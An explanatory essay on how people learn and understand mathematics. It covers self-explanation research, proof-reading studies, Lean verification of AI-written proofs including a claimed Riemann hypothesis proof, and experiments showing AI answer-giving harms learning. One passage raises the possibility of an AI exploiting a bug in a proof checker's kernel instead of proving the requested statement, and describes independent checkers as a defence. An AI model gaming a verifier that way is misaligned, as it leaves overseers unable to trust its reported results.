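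Later researchers controlled the time more strictly and got less encouraging results. In two studies that Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) cite in *Practice Less, Explain More*, self-explanation lost its advantage when the other learners used the extra time to practise more problems. In their meta-analysis, Barbieri and colleagues found that worked examples helped less in studies that added prompts to self-explain. Those studies may have differed from the rest in other ways, so this doesn't show that explaining is bad for people. But telling everyone to explain everything evidently doesn't reliably turn weak students into strong ones.

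### Seventeen problems or fifty-nine

The disappointing results may be partly because people often explain things badly and nobody corrects them. Chen and colleagues used AI to supply the corrections. They recruited adults online who knew some algebra but had taken few college mathematics courses, and gave them an hour to practise introductory calculus. All the learners had to keep trying each problem until they got it right, and could ask for hints. One group then went straight to the next problem. A second group first had to choose the correct explanation of the answer from three options. The third group had to write an explanation, which an AI marked as wrong, partly right or right. After two unsuccessful attempts at explaining, the learner saw an example of a good explanation.

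One question is how a function can be continuous at a point but not differentiable there, as |x| is at 0. The graph of |x| has no gap at 0, but it has a corner, with a slope of −1 on the left and 1 on the right. In a sample exchange, a learner first writes "Because it is what it is", and then mentions a sharp corner. The AI's feedback on the second attempt is to add that the two slopes don't match.

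Writing explanations took so long that the third group finished fewer than a third as many problems as the first, but its members did about equally well on the final test:

| | No explanation | Chose an explanation | Wrote an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners | 29 | 35 | 28 |
| Problems completed in the hour | 58.9 | 43.8 | 16.9 |
| Score before | 75.2% | 75.4% | 76.0% |
| Score after | 84.6% | 81.3% | 85.2% |

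The difference between 84.6% and 85.2% is too small to mean anything, but the groups were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage for either method. The learners also averaged about 75% before they began, so they had limited room to improve.

Chen and colleagues were more interested in transfer questions, some of which couldn't be answered from the information given. Suppose a function equals x² up to x = 1, where its slope is 2, and continues without a gap, but you don't know its slope to the right of 1. You can't say whether the function is differentiable at 1. You have to know what differentiability depends on to recognise this, so the question is a good test of understanding.

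On questions of this kind, learners who had written explanations during practice gave better explanations than learners who had only solved problems, by about 12 percentage points. Chen and colleagues report a p-value of 0.030 for this difference, although their other figures give about 0.04. The learners who had written explanations also chose the right answer to these questions more often, by 9 points, but that difference was not significant. Across all the transfer questions, their explanations scored 7 points higher, which just missed significance.

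The 12-point difference rests on only two questions per learner. An AI model marked the explanations, though its marks agreed fairly well with those of human graders in a pilot study. More importantly, one group had spent an hour writing explanations and getting them corrected, while the other had written none. The first group may have understood differentiability better, or may just have learned what a full answer looks like. Chen and colleagues also point out that they can't separate the effect of writing an explanation from the effects of the feedback and the model explanations.

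Even so, the experiment is evidence against the idea that solving more problems leads to more learning. The people who wrote explanations solved 42 fewer problems, and there is no sign that they learned less.

### How much guidance

Lee and Anderson (2013), in *Student Learning*, describe the question of how much guidance learners need as a "seemingly unending controversy". It persists partly because people disagree about what counts as guidance. When Kirschner, Sweller and Clark attacked minimal guidance in 2006, they put problem-based and inquiry learning in the same category as leaving pupils to discover things alone. Cindy Hmelo-Silver and colleagues replied the following year that this was unfair, because in a good inquiry lesson the teacher gives pupils a great deal of support, such as breaking the task up or directing their attention to what matters. On this account, inquiry works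 because pupils have guidance, so Hmelo-Silver and colleagues were not defending the unguided discovery that Kirschner and colleagues had the strongest evidence against.

A 2011 meta-analysis by Louis Alfieri and colleagues examined unassisted and guided discovery separately. Learners generally did worse with unassisted discovery than with explicit instruction, but they generally did better with guided discovery than with other kinds of instruction, including explicit teaching.

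Supporters of discovery can fairly cite the second result, but Alfieri and colleagues counted asking learners to explain material as a form of guided discovery. By that standard, Chi's pupils were discovering how the blood circulates while they read about it in a textbook. They did discover something, since nobody had told them that the septum was like a wall, but they did not derive the circulation of the blood, which took William Harvey years of work. The evidence for guided discovery is therefore partly evidence that people can learn a great deal from a text if they think about it.

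### What the reader has to supply

If people learn more when they explain a solution to themselves, the benefit might come from having the explanation or from producing it. If having it is enough, a teacher could save time by including it in the solution. LearnLab's *Hausmann Study* tested these two possibilities, and its preliminary results favour producing the explanation. In 19 studies of pupils working in small groups, Noreen Webb similarly found that those who gave detailed explanations tended to do well, while those who received them mostly did no better than others. This evidence is weaker because pupils who already understand a topic are better able to explain it.

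Chi and colleagues analysed what their biology passage left out and concluded that a text that spelled out all the connections would be "ridiculously long". In practice, then, teachers can't supply every explanation. Readers always have some gaps to fill, and these gaps differ from reader to reader.

Filling a gap is somewhat like deriving, but it doesn't have to involve finding any of the steps. In 1997, Alexander Renkl compared how college students studied worked examples and, as Atkinson and colleagues report, found two successful styles. Some students predicted the next step and then checked it. Others read the step first, then worked out its purpose and which principle justified it. The first style is a little like deriving, although the answer is on the next line. Students who used the second style found none of the steps and still did well. Both groups thought about why the solution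 went the way it did.

Most of Renkl's students did neither. They spent very little time on the examples and missed most of the chances to explain anything. People who derive their results therefore have a real advantage over the typical reader, because it is much easier to read the next step of a proof without thinking than to find it without thinking. But this is an advantage over careless reading, and a reader who stops at the knot and asks why the solution doesn't start with the block is already doing much of what the person who found the solution had to do, with the answer in view.

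## What checking a solution shows, and how people misjudge what they understand

A reader can also ask something narrower about a solution, which is whether it is correct. Take the claim that n⁴ + 4 is never prime when n is a whole number greater than 1. This is a complete proof:

> For every n, n⁴ + 4 = (n² + 2n + 2)(n² − 2n + 2). The smaller factor equals (n − 1)² + 1, which is at least 2 when n > 1. So n⁴ + 4 is the product of two whole numbers greater than 1, and is not prime.

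Anyone who can multiply out brackets can verify this in a couple of minutes, and will then know that the claim is true as surely as the person who found the proof. So verification can fully replace derivation if you only want to know that a result is true. But someone who has only checked the proof may have no idea where the two factors came from, or whether n⁴ + 1 has a similar pair.

### Trying to break the proof

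A more active reader tries to break the proof, for example by looking for the step that needs n to be greater than 1. Multiplying out the brackets works for any n, so it must be the step about the smaller factor. When n = 1, that factor is 1 and 1⁴ + 4 is 5, which is prime, so the claim is false without the assumption.

The proof also starts with the factors without showing where they came from. They differ only in the sign of 2n, so their product has the form (A + B)(A − B) = A² − B², with A = n² + 2 and B = 2n. Whoever found the proof therefore probably added 4n² to n⁴ + 4 to make (n² + 2)², then subtracted it again. This is close to completing the square, the trick that gives the quadratic formula.

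The reader can now change the 4. If it becomes 1, the claim fails, because n = 2 gives 17, which is prime. The trick doesn't work here because it turns n⁴ + 1 into (n² + 1)² − 2n², and 2n² is not the square of a whole number. If the 4 becomes 64, the trick gives (n² + 8)² − 16n². Since 16n² is the square of 4n, the factors are n² + 4n + 8 and n² − 4n + 8. The smaller one equals (n − 2)² + 4, which is never less than 4, so this version doesn't need n to be greater than 1. For n = 1, n⁴ + 64 is 65, which is 13 × 5.

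We test understanding by asking people to explain a result, adapt it and say what depends on each assumption. This reader can do all three, because active checking consists of asking oneself the same questions. The reader has not derived the original result, since the factors were on the page from the start, but has derived the version with 64.

### How people read proofs

Students are often poor even at the narrower task. Annie and John Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, showed eight undergraduates four attempts to prove that if n² is a multiple of 3, then so is n. One attempt proved the converse, that if n is a multiple of 3, then so is n². At first the students judged fewer than half of the attempts correctly, which is no better than guessing. By the end of the interview they were right about four times in five, although the interviewer had taught them nothing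 and had only asked them to reread and reconsider the arguments. Eight students is a small group, but the improvement suggests that many of them could have found the errors earlier and hadn't looked for them.

Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock (2012) tracked readers' eye movements for *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*. Undergraduates spent a larger share of their time on the formulas than mathematicians did. The mathematicians moved back and forth between lines more often, apparently looking for the unstated reason one line followed from another.

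Mathematicians don't always agree about what counts as valid, though. When Inglis and colleagues showed 109 of them a short argument in undergraduate calculus, some accepted it as a proof and others rejected it. Whether every step follows depends partly on how large a step the reader will accept without further explanation. Mathematicians also often read proofs for reasons other than checking them. In a 2014 survey by Juan Pablo Mejia-Ramos and Keith Weber, many said they were willing to believe a proof because a journal had published it, and read proofs to find ideas for their own work.

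University teachers commonly test whether students understand a proof by asking them to write it out, which a good memory can do. Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2012) proposed a better test in *An Assessment Model for Proof Comprehension in Undergraduate Mathematics*. It has seven dimensions, which the proof about n⁴ + 4 can illustrate:

| Dimension | A question about n⁴ + 4 |
|---|---|
| Meaning of terms and statements | What does it mean for a number not to be prime? |
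| Logical status of statements | Why is it enough to produce two factors greater than 1? |
| Justification of claims | Why is (n − 1)² + 1 at least 2? |
| Summary of the main idea | How can you get the factors in one move? |
| Division into parts | Which part finds the factors, and which rules out a factor of 1? |
| Transfer of the method | Is n⁴ + 64 ever prime? |
| Illustration with examples | What does the proof give when n = 3? |

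Someone who has verified the proof can answer the questions about meaning, logical status and justification, which concern single statements. Verification helps much less with the other four, which concern the proof as a whole. A student can also do well on one dimension and badly on another. For example, a student might calculate that n = 3 gives 85 = 17 × 5 but be unable to state the proof's main idea.

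Reading of this kind can improve quickly. In *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension*, Hodds, Alcock and Inglis (2014) gave some undergraduates a short booklet on how to explain each line of a proof to themselves. These students did better on a comprehension test than those without the training. In a further experiment, in an ordinary lecture course, the trained students still had some advantage about three weeks later. Self-explanation has had mixed results in other subjects, but many students may never have learned to read a proof, which would leave them more room to improve.

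### What a proof assistant certifies

A proof assistant allows no gaps in a proof, which settles disputes about how large a step can be. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks proofs, and it would confirm the factors of n⁴ + 4 without any record of why somebody chose them.

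A proof checker such as Lean also can't confirm that a formal statement expresses what its author meant. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This looks right, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement is therefore false and can't be proved, but Lean still accepts it as meaningful. It would be worse if a faulty definition left a theorem with no cases to cover, because Lean would then accept a proof that established nothing anyone wanted to know.

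*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists four questions that Buzzard asks about any Lean proof written by AI. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the formal statement? Does it exploit a bug in the kernel? Programs can do most of the checking for the last three, but people have to answer the first.

Checking whether a formal statement matches the intended theorem can take a lot of reading. The AI company Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, and the meaning of its theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. In other cases, a mismatch is easy to see once somebody looks. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that in around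 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume so.

The written argument may also differ from the formal one. Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, in which the Lean proof doesn't match the written proof. A reader of the written proof can be sure of the theorem, but has to check its steps separately.

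Bugs in the kernel are a smaller worry. According to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), AI models became good at finding these bugs in 2026, and people began to wonder whether an AI might exploit one instead of proving what it was asked to prove. Breitner has not seen an AI do this without being told to try. The usual precaution is to run several independently written checkers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner went further and wrote a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it is correct.

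### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis states that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The function's zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he made with the company's AI model, Claude. It consisted of 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines, with no readable paper.

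A reader needs only about twenty lines to see what the release proves. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* actively checks them by removing one clause at a time. Without the clause about trivial zeros, the statement is false, because −2 is a zero and its real part isn't ½. Another clause excludes the number 1, where the zeta function has no value. Functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, assigns a value there, about −0.977. David Loeffler's first formal version of the hypothesis left out the clause excluding 1, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the assigned value had been 0, his version would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers.

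Computers did the rest. The Lean and Mathlib communities put the statement in a separate file and used two tools to confirm that it was exactly what Alpöge's code proved. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of them took under 28 minutes. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need more than a year and a half to read the proof. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) points out that nobody has done this.

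A written version wouldn't have helped much. Alpöge first put its length at more than 250,000 pages, then called that figure a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives about 60,000 pages.

So mathematicians could be certain of the theorem without an argument they could follow. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," Buzzard said, as quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026). His remark is fair about the theorem as a whole, but people did know something about the plan of the proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) summarizes it in three steps. Deep results in number theory put an upper limit on certain sums over the primes. A zero to the right of the line where the real part is ½ would conflict with that limit, so there can't be one. A symmetry of the zeta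 function then rules out zeros to the left.

With this plan, a reader can say what would be missing without the symmetry, but not why the limit on the sums holds, which is the hard part. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide that goes into more detail. The draft of 22 November deduces the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further claims, none of which it proves outright. This is partial understanding of the kind Hamami and Morris describe.

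People had already accepted results that no one could read in full. Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, discuss the four-colour theorem of 1976, for which a computer checked 1,936 cases, and a 2016 result whose proof takes up about 200 terabytes. They suspected that AI-written proofs would be especially hard to shorten. The Riemann proof is a counterexample, at least in length. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original. But shortening a proof doesn't always make it easier to follow, and their "readable edition" is about four times as long as the compact one.

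AI proofs don't have to stay unread, either. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) covers an earlier AI proof of a weaker relative of the hypothesis, which human experts had already worked through. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil also posted a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. Within hours, Torres notes, readers using AI models reported problems in it. People could rely on Alpöge's proof without being able to read it, but they couldn't rely on Masullo's even though it was readable.

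Formal checking can help people understand a proof, including the person who derived it. Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, had proved a theorem but still had "small lingering doubts" about it. Lean (2026), a set of slides from June, recounts how Johan Commelin led a team that verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Scholze called the proof assistant Lean "an assistant in navigating through the thick jungle that this proof is". In a 2021 account of the project, he said it had made clear what the key step in the argument was doing.

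### Feeling that you understand

People are more likely to overestimate their understanding of a clear page of proof than of 17 million lines of code, because following each line of the proof feels much like understanding the whole.

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) studied a similar mistake in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks, then to write out, step by step, how some of the devices worked and rate themselves again. Their ratings fell, and tended to fall further when they had to answer a specific question, such as how to pick the lock. Rozenblit and Keil call this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for capital cities, recipes and film plots, so people seem to judge their knowledge of these more accurately than their understanding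 of how devices work.

Rozenblit and Keil suggest that people mistake what they can see for what they know. If you look at a bicycle, you can work out much of how it works, and you may not notice how much your explanation depends on having it in view. Rozenblit and Keil also point out that people rarely have to give full explanations, so they seldom discover that they can't. Both points apply to a reader with a proof in front of them. The first may explain why the students who reread Roediger and Karpicke's passage expected to remember more of it than they did.

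When a class is easy to follow, students can overestimate how much they have learned. Louis Deslauriers and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Actual Learning Versus Feeling of Learning in Response to Being Actively Engaged in the Classroom*, compared two ways of teaching introductory physics at Harvard. In one, students tried problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solutions. In the other, an experienced lecturer worked through the same problems while students followed along. The researchers assigned students at random and had them swap methods for a second topic. Students who had tried the problems scored about half a standard deviation higher on a test straight after the class, but felt they had learned less, by about the same amount.

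The likely reason is that a polished lecture is easy to follow, and students take the ease as a sign that they are learning. Students who struggle notice the gaps in what they know. But a class that feels hard isn't necessarily useful. Sweller and Cooper's algebra students struggled more without examples and learned less.

Written mathematics can also be misleadingly smooth, especially when an AI has written it. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, warns that polish can make a gap harder to notice. An extra assumption, or a theorem used where it doesn't apply, may appear between pages of sensible mathematics. Before reading an argument critically, Idrissi asks two or three other models to look for faults, but doesn't count their agreement as independent confirmation because they can make the same mistakes.

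### Tests to run on yourself

Since the feeling of understanding is unreliable, it is better to try something that you could fail:

1. Put the solution away and write out why the result holds, in full sentences. Deciding that you could do it doesn't count, because that is the judgement Rozenblit and Keil found to be wrong.
2. Take each assumption in turn. Find the step that uses it, and look for a case where the claim fails without it.
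3. Work through a small or extreme case by hand. Trying 0 is enough to expose the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem.
4. Change part of the problem and predict what will happen before you work it out.
5. Come back after a week and do a different version, with no notes and no AI.

None of these requires you to derive the result from scratch, and understanding it doesn't require that either. Some also show more than others. Shintani ranks the evidence that someone has a capability, with their own report of it near the bottom, a successful explanation of the central reasoning above that, and success on a suitably controlled new task at the top. By that standard, the changed problem deserves the most weight. You have to mark a written explanation yourself, and the misunderstanding that spoiled it may also stop you noticing the mistake. A prediction about n⁴ + 64 is easier to mark, because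 you can put in n = 1 and check whether 65 is prime.

If you drop an assumption and don't find a counterexample, the theorem may not need the assumption, or you may not have looked hard enough. Going back to the step in the proof that used the assumption will often show which is true.

People are also likely to choose changed problems that they already half know how to solve. It is better to have someone else choose, or to pick an exercise from a book before reading how the book solves it.

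## Experiments in which AI supplies the answer

A student who asks an AI for the answer to an exercise can hand in correct work without solving the exercise or even reading a solution. To find out how this affects learning, researchers have some people practise with AI and others without it. Everyone later takes an unaided test, one without the help available during practice. People with AI tend to do better during practice and worse on the test. How much worse depends on how they used the AI and how carefully the researchers made the comparison.

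### A tutor that gives the answer and one that won't

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. PNAS published the paper in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. The students took part in four 90-minute maths sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's curriculum. In each session, the teacher went over a topic and solved examples on the board, and then the students practised and took a closed-book exam. Teachers had written a similar practice problem for every exam problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the students' grades.

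The classes differed only in how students practiced. The control classes used their textbooks and notes. The other classes had laptops with one of two programs built on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. GPT Base worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Its instructions named the problem and told the model to help the student solve it and follow the student's requests. GPT Tutor also had the correct solution and the teachers' notes on common mistakes, and it was instructed not to give the full solution.

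One problem was to find the line that passes through (−2, 3) and is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. A student with GPT Base could ask for the answer and would usually get one. GPT Tutor would first ask what the student had done so far. If the student hadn't started, it would ask what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If the student saw the 2x and gave the slope as 2 instead of 2/3, it would warn them of the mistake. It would not give the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, so the student had to work it out.

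The control classes averaged 28 marks out of 100 on the practice problems and 32 in the exam. Bastani and colleagues estimate that GPT Base raised the practice average to 42 and GPT Tutor raised it to 65. In the exam, students who had practised with GPT Base scored about five marks less than the control classes, and those who had practised with GPT Tutor scored almost the same. People usually quote these differences as percentages of the control average, which gives practice gains of 48% for GPT Base and 127% for GPT Tutor, and an exam loss of 17% for GPT Base.

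Five marks is about a fifth of a standard deviation, but the estimated loss varies with the method of analysis. The simple comparison of averages that the researchers planned in advance gives a loss of 3.5 marks, and their other analyses give between four and seven.

GPT Tutor largely removed the harm but had no detectable benefit. Its students scored more than twice as high as the control classes in practice but no higher in the exam. Marks that students earn with help are evidently a poor guide to what they can do alone.

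The students didn't realise this. Those with GPT Base thought they had learned as much as the control classes, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam. They may have made the same mistake as the Harvard physics students who thought they learned more from a smooth lecture.

When the researchers asked GPT Base "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, only 51% of its answers were correct. So the students who used it could have done badly because they had learned wrong methods, or because they had copied answers without thinking.

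Bastani and colleagues favour the second explanation. If GPT Base's faulty reasoning had misled students, they should have done especially badly on exam problems that matched the practice problems where it reasoned badly, but there is no clear sign that they did. During practice, students lost about as many marks to the model's arithmetic slips as to its faulty reasoning, although they could have caught the slips by checking the sums. The chat records also show a lot of copying. In the first session, students pasted in the problem or asked for the answer in two thirds of their opening messages to GPT Base. Students with GPT Tutor gradually changed their habits, and by the fourth session their most common opening message was an attempt at the answer.

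Copying probably explains most of the loss, but the model's errors may have contributed. In the same analysis, the estimated exam loss was 3.5 marks for problems that GPT Base always got right, which is not statistically significant. If the estimates are right, errors caused about a third of the loss, but the estimates are too imprecise to rely on. Models have since become far better at school maths, so the part of the loss caused by errors may have disappeared.

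The errors also make the two programs harder to compare. GPT Base showed students answers that were often wrong, while GPT Tutor used the correct answers without showing them. The experiment therefore didn't test the effect of showing students answers that are always correct.

Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch*, notes that the study was also limited to one subject at one school, at a time when chatbots were still new. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan that students tend to use these tools as "an answer machine" and that the team had tested only one tool with fairly simple instructions.

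### Fractions with an AI that is always right

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, avoided the problem of wrong answers by giving GPT-5 the solution to every fraction problem in advance. Anyone who typed "answer?" would get a correct reply at once. They recruited a total of 1,222 American adults online for three experiments, each lasting about 15 minutes.

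In the first experiment, 354 people worked on fraction problems, which started as simple as 5/6 − 1/3 and got as hard as (3/4 − 1/2) × (1/3 + 1/6). Some had the AI in a panel beside the problems. After twelve problems the panel disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People could skip any problem. They knew that wrong answers carried no penalty and that their pay didn't depend on their score, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

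On the last three problems, people who had used AI solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%. But Liu and colleagues recognised that the comparison might be unfair. To exclude people who couldn't do fractions at all, they had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. People with AI could pass this test by copying its answers, so the AI group shrank only from 191 people to 185, while the control group shrank from 163 to 120. This removed many of the weakest people from the control group but few from the AI group, so AI would have looked harmful even if it had no effect.

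The second experiment, with 667 people, corrected this. Everyone first did three easy problems without help, and the researchers excluded people who got none of them right. The two groups lost similar shares of their participants, about 12% and 13%. The researchers also gave the control group a panel showing solutions they had already seen, and removed it before the final problems so that both groups had something taken away at that point.

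The gap became much smaller. The AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%, which is still a statistically significant difference. The AI group skipped 10% and the control group 7%, but that difference could easily be due to chance. When Liu and colleagues looked only at people who had got all three easy problems right, the AI group solved 78% and the control group 85%. The loss seems real, but it is about a third of what the first experiment suggested.

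Some of the six-point gap came from skipped problems, which counted as wrong. Of the problems they attempted, the AI group solved about 79% and the control group about 83%. One of the test's three problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had also appeared during practice, when the control group had to work it out themselves but the AI group could ask the AI for the answer.

The third experiment used reading instead of fractions. People read two short texts on a subject, such as whether esports are sports, and chose how the author of the second would respond to the first. After five of these questions with or without AI, they answered three alone. The 85 people who had used AI got 76% right, compared with 89% for the 83 who had worked without it. The AI group also skipped more questions, 8% against 1%, counting any answer given in under five seconds as a skip. Both differences are statistically significant.

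The people who had been getting answers from AI probably did worse because they didn't try as hard once it was gone. It is unlikely that adults became worse at reading in ten minutes, or that five practice questions made the control group much better at it.

### Askers of answers and askers of hints

At the end of the second fraction experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used the AI. Most had used it mainly to get answers. These are their results on the three final problems, with the control group for comparison:

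| Use of AI | People | Solved | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| None | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% |

The people who asked for hints did about as well as the control group, and those who asked for answers did much worse. But people chose for themselves how to use the AI, so these results don't show that asking for hints is safe or that asking for answers is harmful. Those who asked for answers may have been less interested in fractions, or worse at them, to begin with.

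Liu and colleagues checked for this by comparing scores on the three easy problems at the start and found no significant differences between the groups. This is somewhat reassuring, but three one-step problems can't distinguish a person who is fairly good at fractions from one who is very good.

The results of the people who ignored the AI give a reason to doubt that the groups were alike. They worked alone, as the control group did, but solved 89% of the final problems, compared with the control group's 77%. Having an AI without using it is unlikely to have taught them anything. With only 37 people, chance may explain some of the difference, but the people who turned down the AI's answers were probably unusually able or keen. If so, the people who accepted the answers may have been less able or keen than average, and part of their low score would not be due to AI.

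The comparison between the whole AI group and the whole control group doesn't have this weakness, because Liu and colleagues assigned people to the two groups at random. It shows a loss of six points from having the AI available. To find out whether hints would have prevented the loss, they would have had to assign some people to an AI that gives only hints.

### Programmers and a new library

The students in Turkey had just watched a teacher solve similar problems, and most adults have learned fractions at school. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people learning something new. Their 52 programmers used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once.

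The programmers had 35 minutes to write a timer that prints every passing second while other parts of the program run, and a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. Half could also use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which had access to their code and could write a complete solution on request. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as they could and that a quiz would follow.

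The programmers couldn't use AI during the quiz, which asked them to find bugs, read code and answer questions about concepts. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives the average scores as 50% for those who had AI earlier and 67% for those who didn't. The paper reports a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points. Either way, the gap is large and unlikely to be due to chance.

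The AI saved little time in return. People who had it finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Some spent up to 11 minutes of the session writing it questions. However, everyone with AI finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

Shen and Tamkin think the people without AI learned more because they made more mistakes and had to fix them. The typical programmer ran into three errors in the group without AI and one in the group with it. Some of these were only mistyped names, but people learned about Trio by fixing others. For example, Trio relies on functions that can pause to let others run, and a programmer has to write "await" when calling one. If they forget, the function never runs and Python prints a warning. To get rid of the warning, they have to learn what "await" does, which the quiz tested. The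 gap between the two groups' quiz scores was also largest on the questions about finding bugs.

More than half of the programmers had been coding for at least seven years, but none had used the library they were learning. At every level of experience, those with AI scored lower on average than those without it.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of people's screens and sorted the AI users into six groups:

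| What they did | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI find bugs or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
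| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The groups include 24 of the 26 people who had AI. The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 33% on the quiz, while the twelve in the last three averaged about 69%, roughly what people scored without AI.

The row with a score of 86% is the most interesting for anyone who thinks you have to derive a result to understand it. These programmers let the AI write the solution, as the people who scored 39% did, but then asked questions until they understood it. They derived very little, yet did better than most people who had worked alone. However, there were only two of them, so a poor score from one more person who worked this way would have changed the average a lot.

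The group that asked only about concepts was larger but still small, at seven people. They ran into many errors and fixed them without help. They also finished sooner than everyone except those who left all the coding to the AI, so learning something didn't take them much longer.

Nobody assigned these people to their groups either, and Anthropic acknowledges the analysis doesn't show that the way people used AI caused their scores. In the third row, poor understanding could well have caused the way people used AI. A programmer who can't make sense of Trio will probably keep asking the AI to fix things, take a long time and do badly on the quiz, whatever the AI does.

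One comparison suggests that thinking matters more than mechanical effort. People who typed out the AI's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it, but scored about the same on the quiz.

Unlike the students in Turkey, the programmers seem to have noticed that they were learning less. Those without AI rated their own learning higher. Some of those with AI wrote afterwards that they had been "lazy", or that they wished they had paid more attention to how the library worked.

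Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies show how hard it is to stop people using AI. In the first, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without it used it anyway. In the second, which had stricter instructions, about 25% did. Shen and Tamkin then moved to a different recruitment platform and watched participants' screens. Liu and colleagues also recruited online, and asked people not to use AI or other outside help. If some did anyway, this could have distorted their results in either direction.

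### Homework since ChatGPT

None of these experiments shows what happens when students use AI for years. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for signs of long-term effects in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths-learning platform. They couldn't see who had used AI, so they compared word problems with problems that require students to read a graph and move things around on the screen. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds, but the graph problems are harder to give to a chatbot.

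Before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, the time students spent on word problems and graph problems changed in much the same way. Over the next eleven quarters, the time spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 27% among college students, 31% among high school students and 9% among middle school students. There was no detectable change among fifth-graders, who are probably the least likely to use a chatbot on their own.

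Spending less time isn't necessarily bad, since students might have found quicker ways to learn. To check this, Rismanchian and colleagues looked at a test that colleges use to place new students in maths courses. Some students take it at home and others under supervision. At home, the time they spent on word problems fell by 12% relative to graph problems. Under supervision it didn't change, so students don't seem to have become faster at word problems in general.

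They also appear to remember less. In 6,698 supervised answers to randomly chosen questions, the odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25% relative to a graph problem. A fall of that size would lower a student's chance of being right from 60% to about 53%. The true fall in the odds could plausibly be anything from 2% to 44%. Among students who took the test at home, the odds rose by 85%, presumably because many had a chatbot open.

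Rismanchian and colleagues argue that these opposite changes leave AI as the only likely explanation, because a new curriculum or a weaker group of students would have affected both settings in the same way. That conclusion is too strong, because chatbots could have raised scores at home while something else lowered them under supervision. For example, if students who missed school during the pandemic had become worse readers, they would struggle more with word problems than with graphs, and using a chatbot would hide this at home. The researchers found no such decline before ChatGPT's release, which counts against this explanation, but their supervised answers go back only to the middle of 2020.

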